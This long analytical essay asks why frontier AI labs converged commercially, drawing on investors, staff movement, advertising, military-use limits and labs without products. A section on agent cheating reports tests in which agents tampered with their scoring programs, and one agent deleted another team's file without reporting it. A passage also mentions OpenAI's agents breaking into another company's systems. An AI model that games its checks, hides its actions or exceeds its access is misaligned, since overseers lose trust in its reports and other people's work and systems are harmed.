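The labs may have become commercially similar because investors demanded it, or because their founders already wanted to build very large systems and looked for investors who would fund them. An investor's condition matters only if it makes a lab do something it would not have done otherwise. The best evidence is whether the lab changed course before or after the condition was set, and what the lab gave up to comply.

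DeepMind is the clearest case of an owner's power. It asked for independence and Google refused. Ownership explains why DeepMind had to comply when Google reorganised it around products, but not why Google waited to do so until 2023, after ChatGPT appeared.

At OpenAI, the founders' wish for scale came before pressure from investors. OpenAI has said that by late 2017 its leaders, including Musk, had decided to create a for-profit company because they needed far more money for computing. It set up its capped-profit company four months before Microsoft invested. The 2025 restructuring is better evidence of investor pressure, since investors had written it into their terms. But OpenAI's leaders also wanted ordinary shares, and public authorities, rather than investors, made them accept something they had tried to avoid.

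Google's financing terms have probably not changed Anthropic's behaviour so far. Some of the financing Google offered in March 2026 depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, and Google may defer payment if Anthropic misses them, but Anthropic says it has historically exceeded those targets. Anthropic's founders also signed most of their very large computing contracts while they controlled the company and had plenty of cash. Investors have funded at least one lab, Safe Superintelligence, without requiring a product, although on a much smaller scale.

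The evidence mostly suggests that the labs took on these obligations because of their founders' choices, but the obligations now limit what the founders can choose. If Anthropic decided to sell less and do more research, it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments into the 2030s. It has begun planning its own data centres to become somewhat less dependent on suppliers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), but those also need capital.

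A fall in sales would test Anthropic's commitment to its mission more than the years of growth have. If the company missed the revenue targets Google set for it and then rushed out a product its own staff thought unsafe, the financing terms would be a likely cause. If it accepted slower growth and less computing power instead, that would suggest the founders and the trust can still put the mission ahead of what investors want.

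## Hiring and movement of staff between labs

Researchers can leave Anthropic for a rival within weeks, whereas its computing contracts run into the 2030s. Staff who change labs bring methods and expectations with them, a form of normative pressure. Competition for staff can also make labs more alike even when nobody moves, because labs that want the same people have to offer similar pay, computing power and chances to release products.

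### Shared ancestry

Four of the seven labs had at least one founder from OpenAI or Google. Ilya Sutskever left Google to co-found OpenAI. Dario Amodei worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he was vice-president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to an interview transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He then co-founded Anthropic. Arthur Mensch, one of Mistral's three founders, came from DeepMind. Musk had co-chaired OpenAI before he started xAI.

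More labs have since started in the same way. Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines after leaving OpenAI, and Sutskever left to found Safe Superintelligence. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) lists several founders who came from DeepMind. Two of its researchers started Reflection AI in 2024, and David Silver, who led its work on game-playing systems, started Ineffable Intelligence in 2026 with $1.1 billion in initial funding. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to start Discovery Loop.

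Labs' common origins explain their shared technical knowledge better than their similar products. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI about two years before ChatGPT was released, so they could not have learned the chatbot subscription model there. They had seen OpenAI sell metered access to GPT-3, and Anthropic later sold Claude the same way, but people outside OpenAI could also see how it sold GPT-3.

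### Where staff go and how long they stay

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles, found that over 2023 and 2024 engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

These ratios partly reflect the labs' sizes. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and every engineer was equally likely to switch, five would move to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. SignalFire acknowledged that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff accounted for some of the gap. It left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new, and it could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company.

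A newer analysis by Zeki Data, which Nolan reported in August 2026, follows 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It also relies on public information, so it may miss some staff.

| Lab | Staff who stayed two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
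| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | – |

TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that Anthropic's 80 per cent retention rate covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was small.

A lab can have many hires per departure because few people leave or because it is growing quickly. If its staff grow by a proportion *g* in a year and a proportion *a* leave, it must hire *g* + *a*, so the ratio of hires to departures is

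*R* = (*g* + *a*) / *a*, which gives *a* = *g* / (*R* − 1).

By this formula, about 7 per cent of Anthropic's research and engineering staff left in a year, against 21 per cent of OpenAI's. The estimate is rough because Zeki's growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. But SignalFire's retention rates imply similar annual losses of about 11 per cent for Anthropic and 18 per cent for OpenAI. Anthropic therefore seems to keep its staff better, although growth explains much of its 22 to 1 ratio.

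DeepMind's position has changed most. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about 12 people for every one who left, compared with about two in 2026. Of those who left in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Together, these direct rivals took 60 per cent of the people who left, enough to spread knowledge of how DeepMind works.

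### Meta's superintelligence group

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to buy expertise it lacked. SiliconANGLE (2025) linked Meta's new superintelligence group to problems with Llama 4 Behemoth, a large model that Meta had previewed but not released. To recruit Alexandr Wang and members of his team, Meta invested $14.3 billion in his company, Scale AI, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Meta also agreed to buy the venture capital firm of Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, then chief executive of Safe Superintelligence.

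Meta hired three researchers who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office after working at DeepMind. Within days it had signed four more from OpenAI (Gurman and Wagner, 2025), including Shengjia Zhao, who became Meta's chief scientist for AI. Several others at OpenAI turned Meta down.

The best-known figure from the campaign, $100 million, is disputed. Sam Altman said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of that size, and even more in yearly pay. *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025) recounts a staff meeting at which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, called this claim dishonest. Bosworth told employees that only some recruits received $100 million offers, and that the sum was total compensation. Wired reported that it covered the first year of larger multi-year deals. The sum is about 250 times the $400,000 that Fortune (2025) gave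 as the median pay for a research scientist at Meta. Fortune also reported a package above $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models.

Large offers did not guarantee that recruits would stay. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that several of Meta's prized recruits had quickly left, some for OpenAI. Andrew Tulloch had worked at Meta for 11 years before joining OpenAI and co-founding Thinking Machines. Meta reportedly offered him up to $1.5 billion to return, subject to conditions. He refused but later returned on undisclosed terms, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026). Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that he delayed his second departure until Meta had launched its Muse assistant in September 2026. He then went to Anthropic.

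Meta was still recruiting from OpenAI that summer. Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI earlier that year and then joined Meta.

### Matching pay

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told staff that the departures felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", in a message quoted by Quartz. He also said that OpenAI was reviewing its pay. In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former employees sell $6.6 billion of their shares. It had held such sales before Meta's recruiting campaign, but the campaign gave it another reason to let staff turn shares into cash.

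Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers. According to OODA Loop, Amodei said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. Anthropic was able to refuse partly because its shares were rising so fast. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reported that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the listing price in November 2026. Early employees probably hold far more than recent ones, so most stakes may be much smaller than the average.

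Paying staff in shares gives a lab a reason to become more commercial. Shares attract recruits only if the company looks likely to grow and staff can eventually sell them, which favours rising revenue, regular share sales and a stock market listing. Google cannot offer a comparable early stake in DeepMind. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that shares in OpenAI and Anthropic were one reason for the departures from DeepMind, along with cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale and frustration at Google's competitive position.

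Researchers also care about computing power and influence over what a lab builds, according to Axios. A lab that promises more computing power has to pay for it, so competition for researchers increases the need for revenue, which already pushes labs towards large customers.

Some employers try to stop staff from leaving. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were using strict noncompete agreements, which temporarily bar people from joining a competitor. Such agreements should slow the spread of practices between labs, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce them.

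### Purpose as a recruiting advantage

If labs became identical, candidates would have little reason besides pay to choose one over another. A distinct purpose helps a lab recruit people who value it, but DeepMind's purpose seems to have become less distinct. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind also tightened its review of papers and delayed some by six months to keep rivals from using its research.

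Hiring and departures may be making DeepMind's staff more specialised. Among recent leavers, 19.2 per cent specialised in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, compared with 15.6 per cent of joiners. The lab gained people in robotics and machine learning for science. But scientists have left as well as product builders, including 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, its protein-structure system.

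Anthropic screens candidates for commitment to its mission. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* that interviewers have asked some candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. The company also does not negotiate pay. But candidates can guess which answer the interviewer wants, and some spend thousands of dollars on coaching. Amodei has reportedly worried that newer recruits are coming for the money.

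Amodei also uses recruits to influence other labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He claimed that those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Fore quotes an earlier version of this claim, from 2024, in which Amodei said that a rival eventually tires of such explanations and sets up a team "doing the same thing".

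Candidates can lead a lab to adopt another lab's practice by turning down its job offers, and figures on job changes would not record this influence. Once a rival copies one of Anthropic's practices, that practice no longer gives candidates a reason to prefer Anthropic. A lab's purpose will probably help it recruit for longest when rivals would have to give up too much to follow the same purpose.

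Amodei's account is plausible, but he has an interest in believing it and does not name the practices or the companies. The best-documented candidate for such a practice is the safety framework, which OpenAI and DeepMind adopted after Anthropic. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, cautions that large labs under similar regulatory pressure may have developed some of these similarities in parallel. In its footnotes, OpenAI credits Anthropic's reports but does not mention recruits.

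### Resignations and letters

Staff who dislike a lab's commercial direction can leave or try to change it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. Such resignations embarrass a lab but also remove the people most likely to oppose its next commercial decision. If those people join the same rival, the two labs' staffs become less alike.

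The following month, current and former employees of several labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and asked the companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. Staff can also push for a rival's policy without changing jobs. In 2026 hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI urged their companies to join Anthropic in refusing certain military uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

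The letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, was less of a protest. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter did not ask any company to slow down yet.

| Employer | Signatories on the first day |
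|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

These figures come from a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman made a similar point on a podcast, saying "we may have to pace" AI development.

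Staff and managers therefore largely agreed, so the letter is weak evidence of resistance to commercial pressure and better evidence of shared professional norms. The career of John Schulman, the first signatory listed, shows how people can carry such norms between labs. He co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and was chief scientist of Thinking Machines when he signed. But the signatories may have reached the same view separately, because all of them had just learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

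### Whether recruits changed what labs sell

If staff spread a commercial practice, it should appear mainly at labs that have just hired people who used it elsewhere. The hiring lab must not have planned the practice beforehand, and the new team needs enough authority to introduce it. If *H*₀ and *H*₁ are the shares of hiring labs that had the practice before and after, and *N*₀ and *N*₁ are the same shares for the other labs, the estimated effect is

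*E* = (*H*₁ − *H*₀) − (*N*₁ − *N*₀).

Suppose no lab has the practice at first, and a year later three of the four hiring labs and two of the four others have it. The effect is then 25 percentage points, which is a difference of one lab. With so few labs, the details of each case matter more than the average.

Hiring from Anthropic seems an unlikely cause of OpenAI's turn towards business customers in 2026. In 2023 and 2024, engineers moved mostly from OpenAI to Anthropic, and if that was still true, they were more likely to bring OpenAI's habits to Anthropic than the reverse. A few influential recruits from Anthropic could still have mattered, but Fidji Simo, who announced the change, had come from Facebook and Instacart, and she cited Anthropic's success as the reason for it.

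Google reorganised DeepMind around products in April 2023, when the lab was still hiring about 12 people for every one who left. Departures grew only after the reorganisation.

Meta is the strongest case for new staff influencing a lab's strategy. It recruited heavily from labs that sold closed models, and within a year it launched a closed flagship. But Zuckerberg had already signalled greater caution about open weights in July 2025, when many of the recruits had barely arrived. Disappointment with Llama 4 could have caused both the hiring and the change of strategy. Meta later published the weights of another large model while Wang still led its AI work, so the new team had not brought a fixed preference for closed models.

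Researchers may be the wrong people to follow, since managers and sales staff are more likely to introduce commercial practices and Zeki's data excludes both. SignalFire (2026) studied the wider workforce of six labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that their organisation charts were "converging with those of big tech", with similar proportions of staff in sales, marketing and design. Recruitment and human resources made up 9.2 per cent of staff, a higher share than at the large technology companies. SignalFire attributed the change to the labs' commercialisation, which would mean that the new sales departments resulted from the commercial strategy. Its figures combine the six labs, so they cannot show whether the labs have become more like one another.

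The break-up of a start-up would be a fairer test, because its staff leave for reasons unrelated to their next employer's plans. Four co-founders left Thinking Machines in the year to August 2026, including Lilian Weng, who left partly for her health. She reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Researchers could compare what the new employers do in the year after hiring such people with what those employers had already announced. The test would work better for research methods than for sales, since people like Weng have more authority over research.

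## Advertising, military limits and labs without products

Some practices have stayed with one or two labs, even though the labs hire from one another and rent computers from the same suppliers. OpenAI sells advertising in its chatbot, while Anthropic has refused to. The US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) cancelled Anthropic's contracts because the company insisted on limits to military use of its models. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised billions of dollars without selling anything.

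### Advertising in chatbots

At Harvard in May 2024, Sam Altman called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI and said he found combining ads with AI unsettling. In January 2026 the company announced a test of ads for Americans on the free version of ChatGPT or its cheapest paid plan, and the ads appeared in February.

OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that its ads had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in less than 200 days. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were on sale in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. The October figure includes anyone who had bought an ad since the launch, so some may already have stopped.

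Ads still brought in only about 2 per cent of OpenAI's annualized revenue, or roughly a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. OpenAI says the ads help pay for the free version, the same reason it gave in 2023 for charging $20 a month.

In February 2026, days before the first ads appeared in ChatGPT, Anthropic announced that Claude would remain ad-free. It argued that people tell a chatbot private things, and that a company paid by advertisers has a reason to keep them talking and steer them towards purchases. If someone mentions sleeping badly, for example, an assistant should look for the cause rather than something to sell. Anthropic did not rule out changing its mind, but promised to explain why if it did.

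OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Even if that is true, longer conversations leave more room for ads. Metered billing, Anthropic's main source of income, also rewards a lab when customers use its models more. But a business sees the cost on its bill and can switch to a cheaper supplier, while someone using a free chatbot may not notice that a conversation has gone on longer than necessary.

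Refusing ads also costs Anthropic very little. Suppose *n* people would see a lab's ads, each bringing in *a* dollars a year, and the lab has other income of *R*. If the ads put off enough customers to lose it a proportion *δ* of that other income, they are worth selling only if

*na* > *δR*.

OpenAI's ads brought in about $1 billion, against about $50 billion from its other sales, so they were worth running as long as they reduced those other sales by less than 2 per cent. If Anthropic had 50 million free users and could also earn $1 from each, it would gain $50 million. Its annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter, so losing about 0.07 per cent of its other sales would cancel the gain. Anthropic's business customers might well dislike ads in a tool their staff use for confidential work.

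The labs attached to advertising businesses have made different choices. Google shows ads alongside AI answers in its search engine, but Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that the company had no plans for them in the Gemini app. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to choose the ads they saw on its social networks. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in answers from Grok, xAI's chatbot.

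A lab's founding purpose is a poor guide to its position on advertising. OpenAI began as a non-profit and now sells ads inside conversations. Google, which makes most of its money from advertising, was slower to put ads in its chatbot. The number of non-paying users and how each lab funds them explain more. OpenAI has the largest free audience and no older business to cover its cost, whereas Google can support Gemini with income from search. Anthropic has a smaller consumer business and treats free use as a marketing expense. Its principles and its financial interest both favour refusing ads, so its refusal is weak evidence of which matters more. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had several hundred million free users and still refused.

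### Limits on military use

Anthropic had no general objection to military work. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Department of War gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic also wrote looser rules for these customers than for the public. By January 2026, those rules permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

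A lab founded for safety research had thus come close to being an ordinary defence supplier, but it still restricted some lawful uses of its models. This became a problem in autumn 2025, when the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The order was a direct form of coercive pressure, since a large customer was requiring all its AI suppliers to accept the same terms.

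Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the last two. In emails to the department, Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept these terms.

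Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products could expose the government to sabotage or spying. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

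Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts.

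Part of the Pentagon's case concerns who should decide how the military uses its tools. Hegseth said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department, and Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government, not private companies. The department also argued in court that it could not trust Anthropic, which had criticised the department's views in the press, to ensure the integrity of Anthropic's models. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges suggested that this distrust and AI's unpredictability could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. One of them, Neomi Rao, called Claude "a fundamental black box".

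Every lab's models are unpredictable. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other. It had also backed away from a claim that Anthropic could reach Claude through a back door once the department had installed it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that only trust set Anthropic apart, and that the government had acted to make an example of a critic. The court also noted that the department had kept negotiating after the designation and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

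Anthropic had sued in two courts under different laws, and won in one and lost in the other.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's designation and ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic | The department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain |
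| Supply-chain law at issue | Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful retaliation for speech, a breach of due process and a misuse of the statute | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| What the ruling means | The department may choose its suppliers, but may not impose sweeping penalties on a critic | The department may keep Claude out of its systems, including work on them by contractors |

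The appeals court had already declined to suspend the exclusion in April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

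On the night of 27 February, hours after Trump's order, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement also reflected a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and a requirement for human responsibility over the use of force. It relied largely on existing law and policy for protections that Anthropic had wanted written into its own terms.

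The difference between the two labs' terms may have been small in practice, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its limits. A contractual limit still matters, because a customer that breaks it can face legal consequences even if its conduct is otherwise lawful.

Others in the industry supported Anthropic's right to refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it, and four technology trade associations filed another. The trade associations' support does not show that other labs shared Anthropic's view of autonomous weapons, because a company can oppose government retaliation without wanting the same limits in its own contracts.

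The contract paid Anthropic at most $100 million a year, about half a per cent of the company's annualized revenue in the first quarter of 2026. But Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation might lead customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. According to Nolan, Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. In June Axios had suggested that some investors might discount the shares because the dispute drew attention to Anthropic's duty to balance profit with its mission. Yet neither Anthropic's sales growth nor its share offering visibly suffered.

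Anthropic told the California court that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Companies often say such things, but Anthropic refused to remove the limits after Hegseth had spelled out the penalties, which makes the claim more credible here than for advertising. Refusing may also have helped it recruit, since hundreds of employees at rival labs publicly took its side. Anthropic probably could not have counted on that benefit exceeding the possible loss.

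### Labs without products

Safe Superintelligence has gone furthest in avoiding the market. Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy to build a safe superintelligence and nothing else. By July 2026 it had no revenue and no plans to sell products soon, according to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. LinkedIn listed only 33 employees.

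Even so, Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. Reports of another $2 billion followed in March 2025, and its valuation reached about $30 billion that year. According to the research firm PitchBook, the company had raised $7 billion before Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, reportedly for $5 billion. The deal would let the company increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

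Nvidia can benefit from this investment even if Safe Superintelligence never has a customer. The lab will use Nvidia's chips, and the two companies plan to collaborate on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms. Few other investors could earn a return this way. The lab's funding also depends heavily on Sutskever's reputation, which a less famous founder could not offer.

Spending more on computing power also shortens the time a lab can go without income. A lab with $10 billion that spends $500 million a year could last 20 years, but only two if its spending rose tenfold. The roughly $12 billion that investors have reportedly put into Safe Superintelligence in total would cover about two months of Anthropic's obligations for the year after September 2026. A lab can do without products for a long time if it stays small, but training at the scale of Anthropic or OpenAI would use up its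 money quickly.

SSI's period without a product may already be ending. On 26 August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company could be about to present its first model. This would not necessarily mean a change of plan, because a lab can demonstrate a model without selling it.

Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines, once had no products but now offers Tinker, a platform on which customers adapt models to their own needs. On 15 July 2026 it released Inkling, its first model with open weights, which has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). The lab admitted that Inkling was not the best model available and aimed it at companies that want to train a model further on their own data (Constantin, *Thinking Machines Inkling*, 2026). Publishing the weights makes sense for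 a company that sells tools for adapting them, although rivals can offer similar tools for the same model.

In September Thinking Machines was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported that by November the company was preparing a $5 billion round at about the same valuation, even though a third of its team had left, some for Meta. As a private company, it does not have to publish its earnings, and its valuation reflects only what investors hope it will earn.

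Safe Superintelligence shows that investors will pay for at least two years of research without sales, and Thinking Machines began offering products while it could still raise money easily. Neither company shows that a frontier lab can operate without sales permanently. Google supported DeepMind for nine years before reorganising the lab around products in response to ChatGPT. A lab without customers can work on what it likes for as long as its funder agrees, and the funder may change its mind for reasons unrelated to the research.

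### How often agents cheat

The labs' products also differ in ways that prices and release dates don't show. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it.

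Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average rate of cheating across 25 scenarios. The test covered 20 models, including these seven.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
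| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. But the ranking does not follow founding purpose, since Anthropic, the lab founded for safety research, had a rate about five times OpenAI's. Google's models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so how a lab trains a particular model evidently matters more than why the lab was founded.

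Commercial pressure may have helped reduce cheating, because OpenAI and Anthropic depend most on selling agents to businesses, and a business loses money if an agent only pretends to finish its work. But Google and xAI sell coding agents too. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relayed the concern that such behaviour could do more harm when more is at stake. That is plausible, though these tests used everyday tasks and did not measure it.

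### Who could afford to refuse

Anthropic could do without ads because businesses paid for Claude, and without the Pentagon's contract because it was small. Safe Superintelligence could do without customers because its investors did not ask for any. Each lab had another source of money that let it keep operating. The disagreement over open weights is partly similar, since a lab gives up less by publishing a model if it does not depend on selling access to it.

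These refusals did not stop other labs from adopting the practices. OpenAI's ad business grew although Anthropic refused to run ads, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. The military limits were the most expensive to keep because the government added a penalty much larger than the contract's value. Even so, Anthropic's sales were growing so fast that it never had to choose between keeping the limits and paying for its computers.

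## Which explanation fits the cases

Most of the labs' practices spread, although a few labs were able to refuse some of them. The table compares both kinds of case. The lag is the time between the first lab's launch and the next lab's, and a payoff counts as known if outsiders could already see sales or some other clear benefit.

| Practice | First mover | Typical lag | Payoff known? | Who applied pressure | Explanation best supported |
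|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | OpenAI | 3 to 4 months | Demand yes, profit no | Rivals | Competition, once shared technology made it possible |
| Research lab reorganised around products | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | 5 months | Demand yes, profit no | Google, as owner | Competition, acting through dependence |
| $20 subscription | OpenAI | 7 months | Largely | Customers | Competition |
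| $200 subscription | OpenAI | 4 months | Partly | Rivals | Competition or mimicry |
| Faster flagship releases | None clear | None clear | Partly | Rivals | Shared technology for the pace, competition for the dates |
| Focus on coding agents for businesses | Anthropic | About a year | Sales yes, profit no | Rivals and customers | Competition |
| Shared protocol for tools | Anthropic | Less than a year | Yes | Toolmakers | Competition |
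| Private equity ventures | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | Mimicry, on thin evidence |
| Closed flagship models | OpenAI | About 6 years (Meta) | Yes | Investors | Competition |
| Open weights for weaker models | DeepSeek's R1 as the prompt | 6 to 7 months (OpenAI) | Attention yes, revenue no | Rivals | Mimicry, possibly competition |
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic | 3 to 8 months for the next two labs | No | Safety specialists, later governments | Mimicry and shared norms, then law |
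| Restricted release of dangerous models | Anthropic | Under 3 months | No | US government | Shared technology and government pressure |
| Public benefit corporation | Anthropic | 4 years (OpenAI) | Partly | Investors and state officials | Dependence |
| Filing to sell shares | Anthropic | 1 week | Partly | Need for capital | Competition for investors' money |
| Advertising in the chatbot | OpenAI | Anthropic has not followed | Partly | Cost of free users | Different sources of income |
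| "Any lawful use" by the military | Set by the Department of War | 7 weeks for OpenAI; Anthropic refused | Yes | Department of War | Dependence, which failed to move Anthropic |
| Research without products | Safe Superintelligence | Little copied | No | None | Patient investors |

Competition best explains most of the products and prices. Mimicry is the leading explanation for only three practices: the private equity ventures, OpenAI's open-weight models and the first safety frameworks. Staff movement isn't the leading explanation for any of the practices, though it may have spread research methods that customers never see.

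Part of this pattern comes from the definitions. Competition and mimicry differ in whether the payoff was known, so the payoff column largely determines the last column. Who copied whom is a more independent check. If labs were mimicking each other, practices should spread from the most famous lab, which has been OpenAI since ChatGPT. Yet OpenAI followed Anthropic on coding agents, usage tiers and safety frameworks. The frameworks can still be mimicry, because Anthropic was the lab best known for safety. The other two fit competition better, because OpenAI was copying a smaller rival's commercial success.

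Each lab's own circumstances explain the longest lags better than slow copying does. Meta could have closed its models in 2023, but did so only when it began selling access to them. OpenAI could have become a public benefit corporation years earlier, but did so only when its investors set deadlines.

### DiMaggio and Powell's twelve predictions

DiMaggio and Powell's 1983 article contains twelve predictions about when organisations will grow alike. Six concern single organisations and six concern whole fields.

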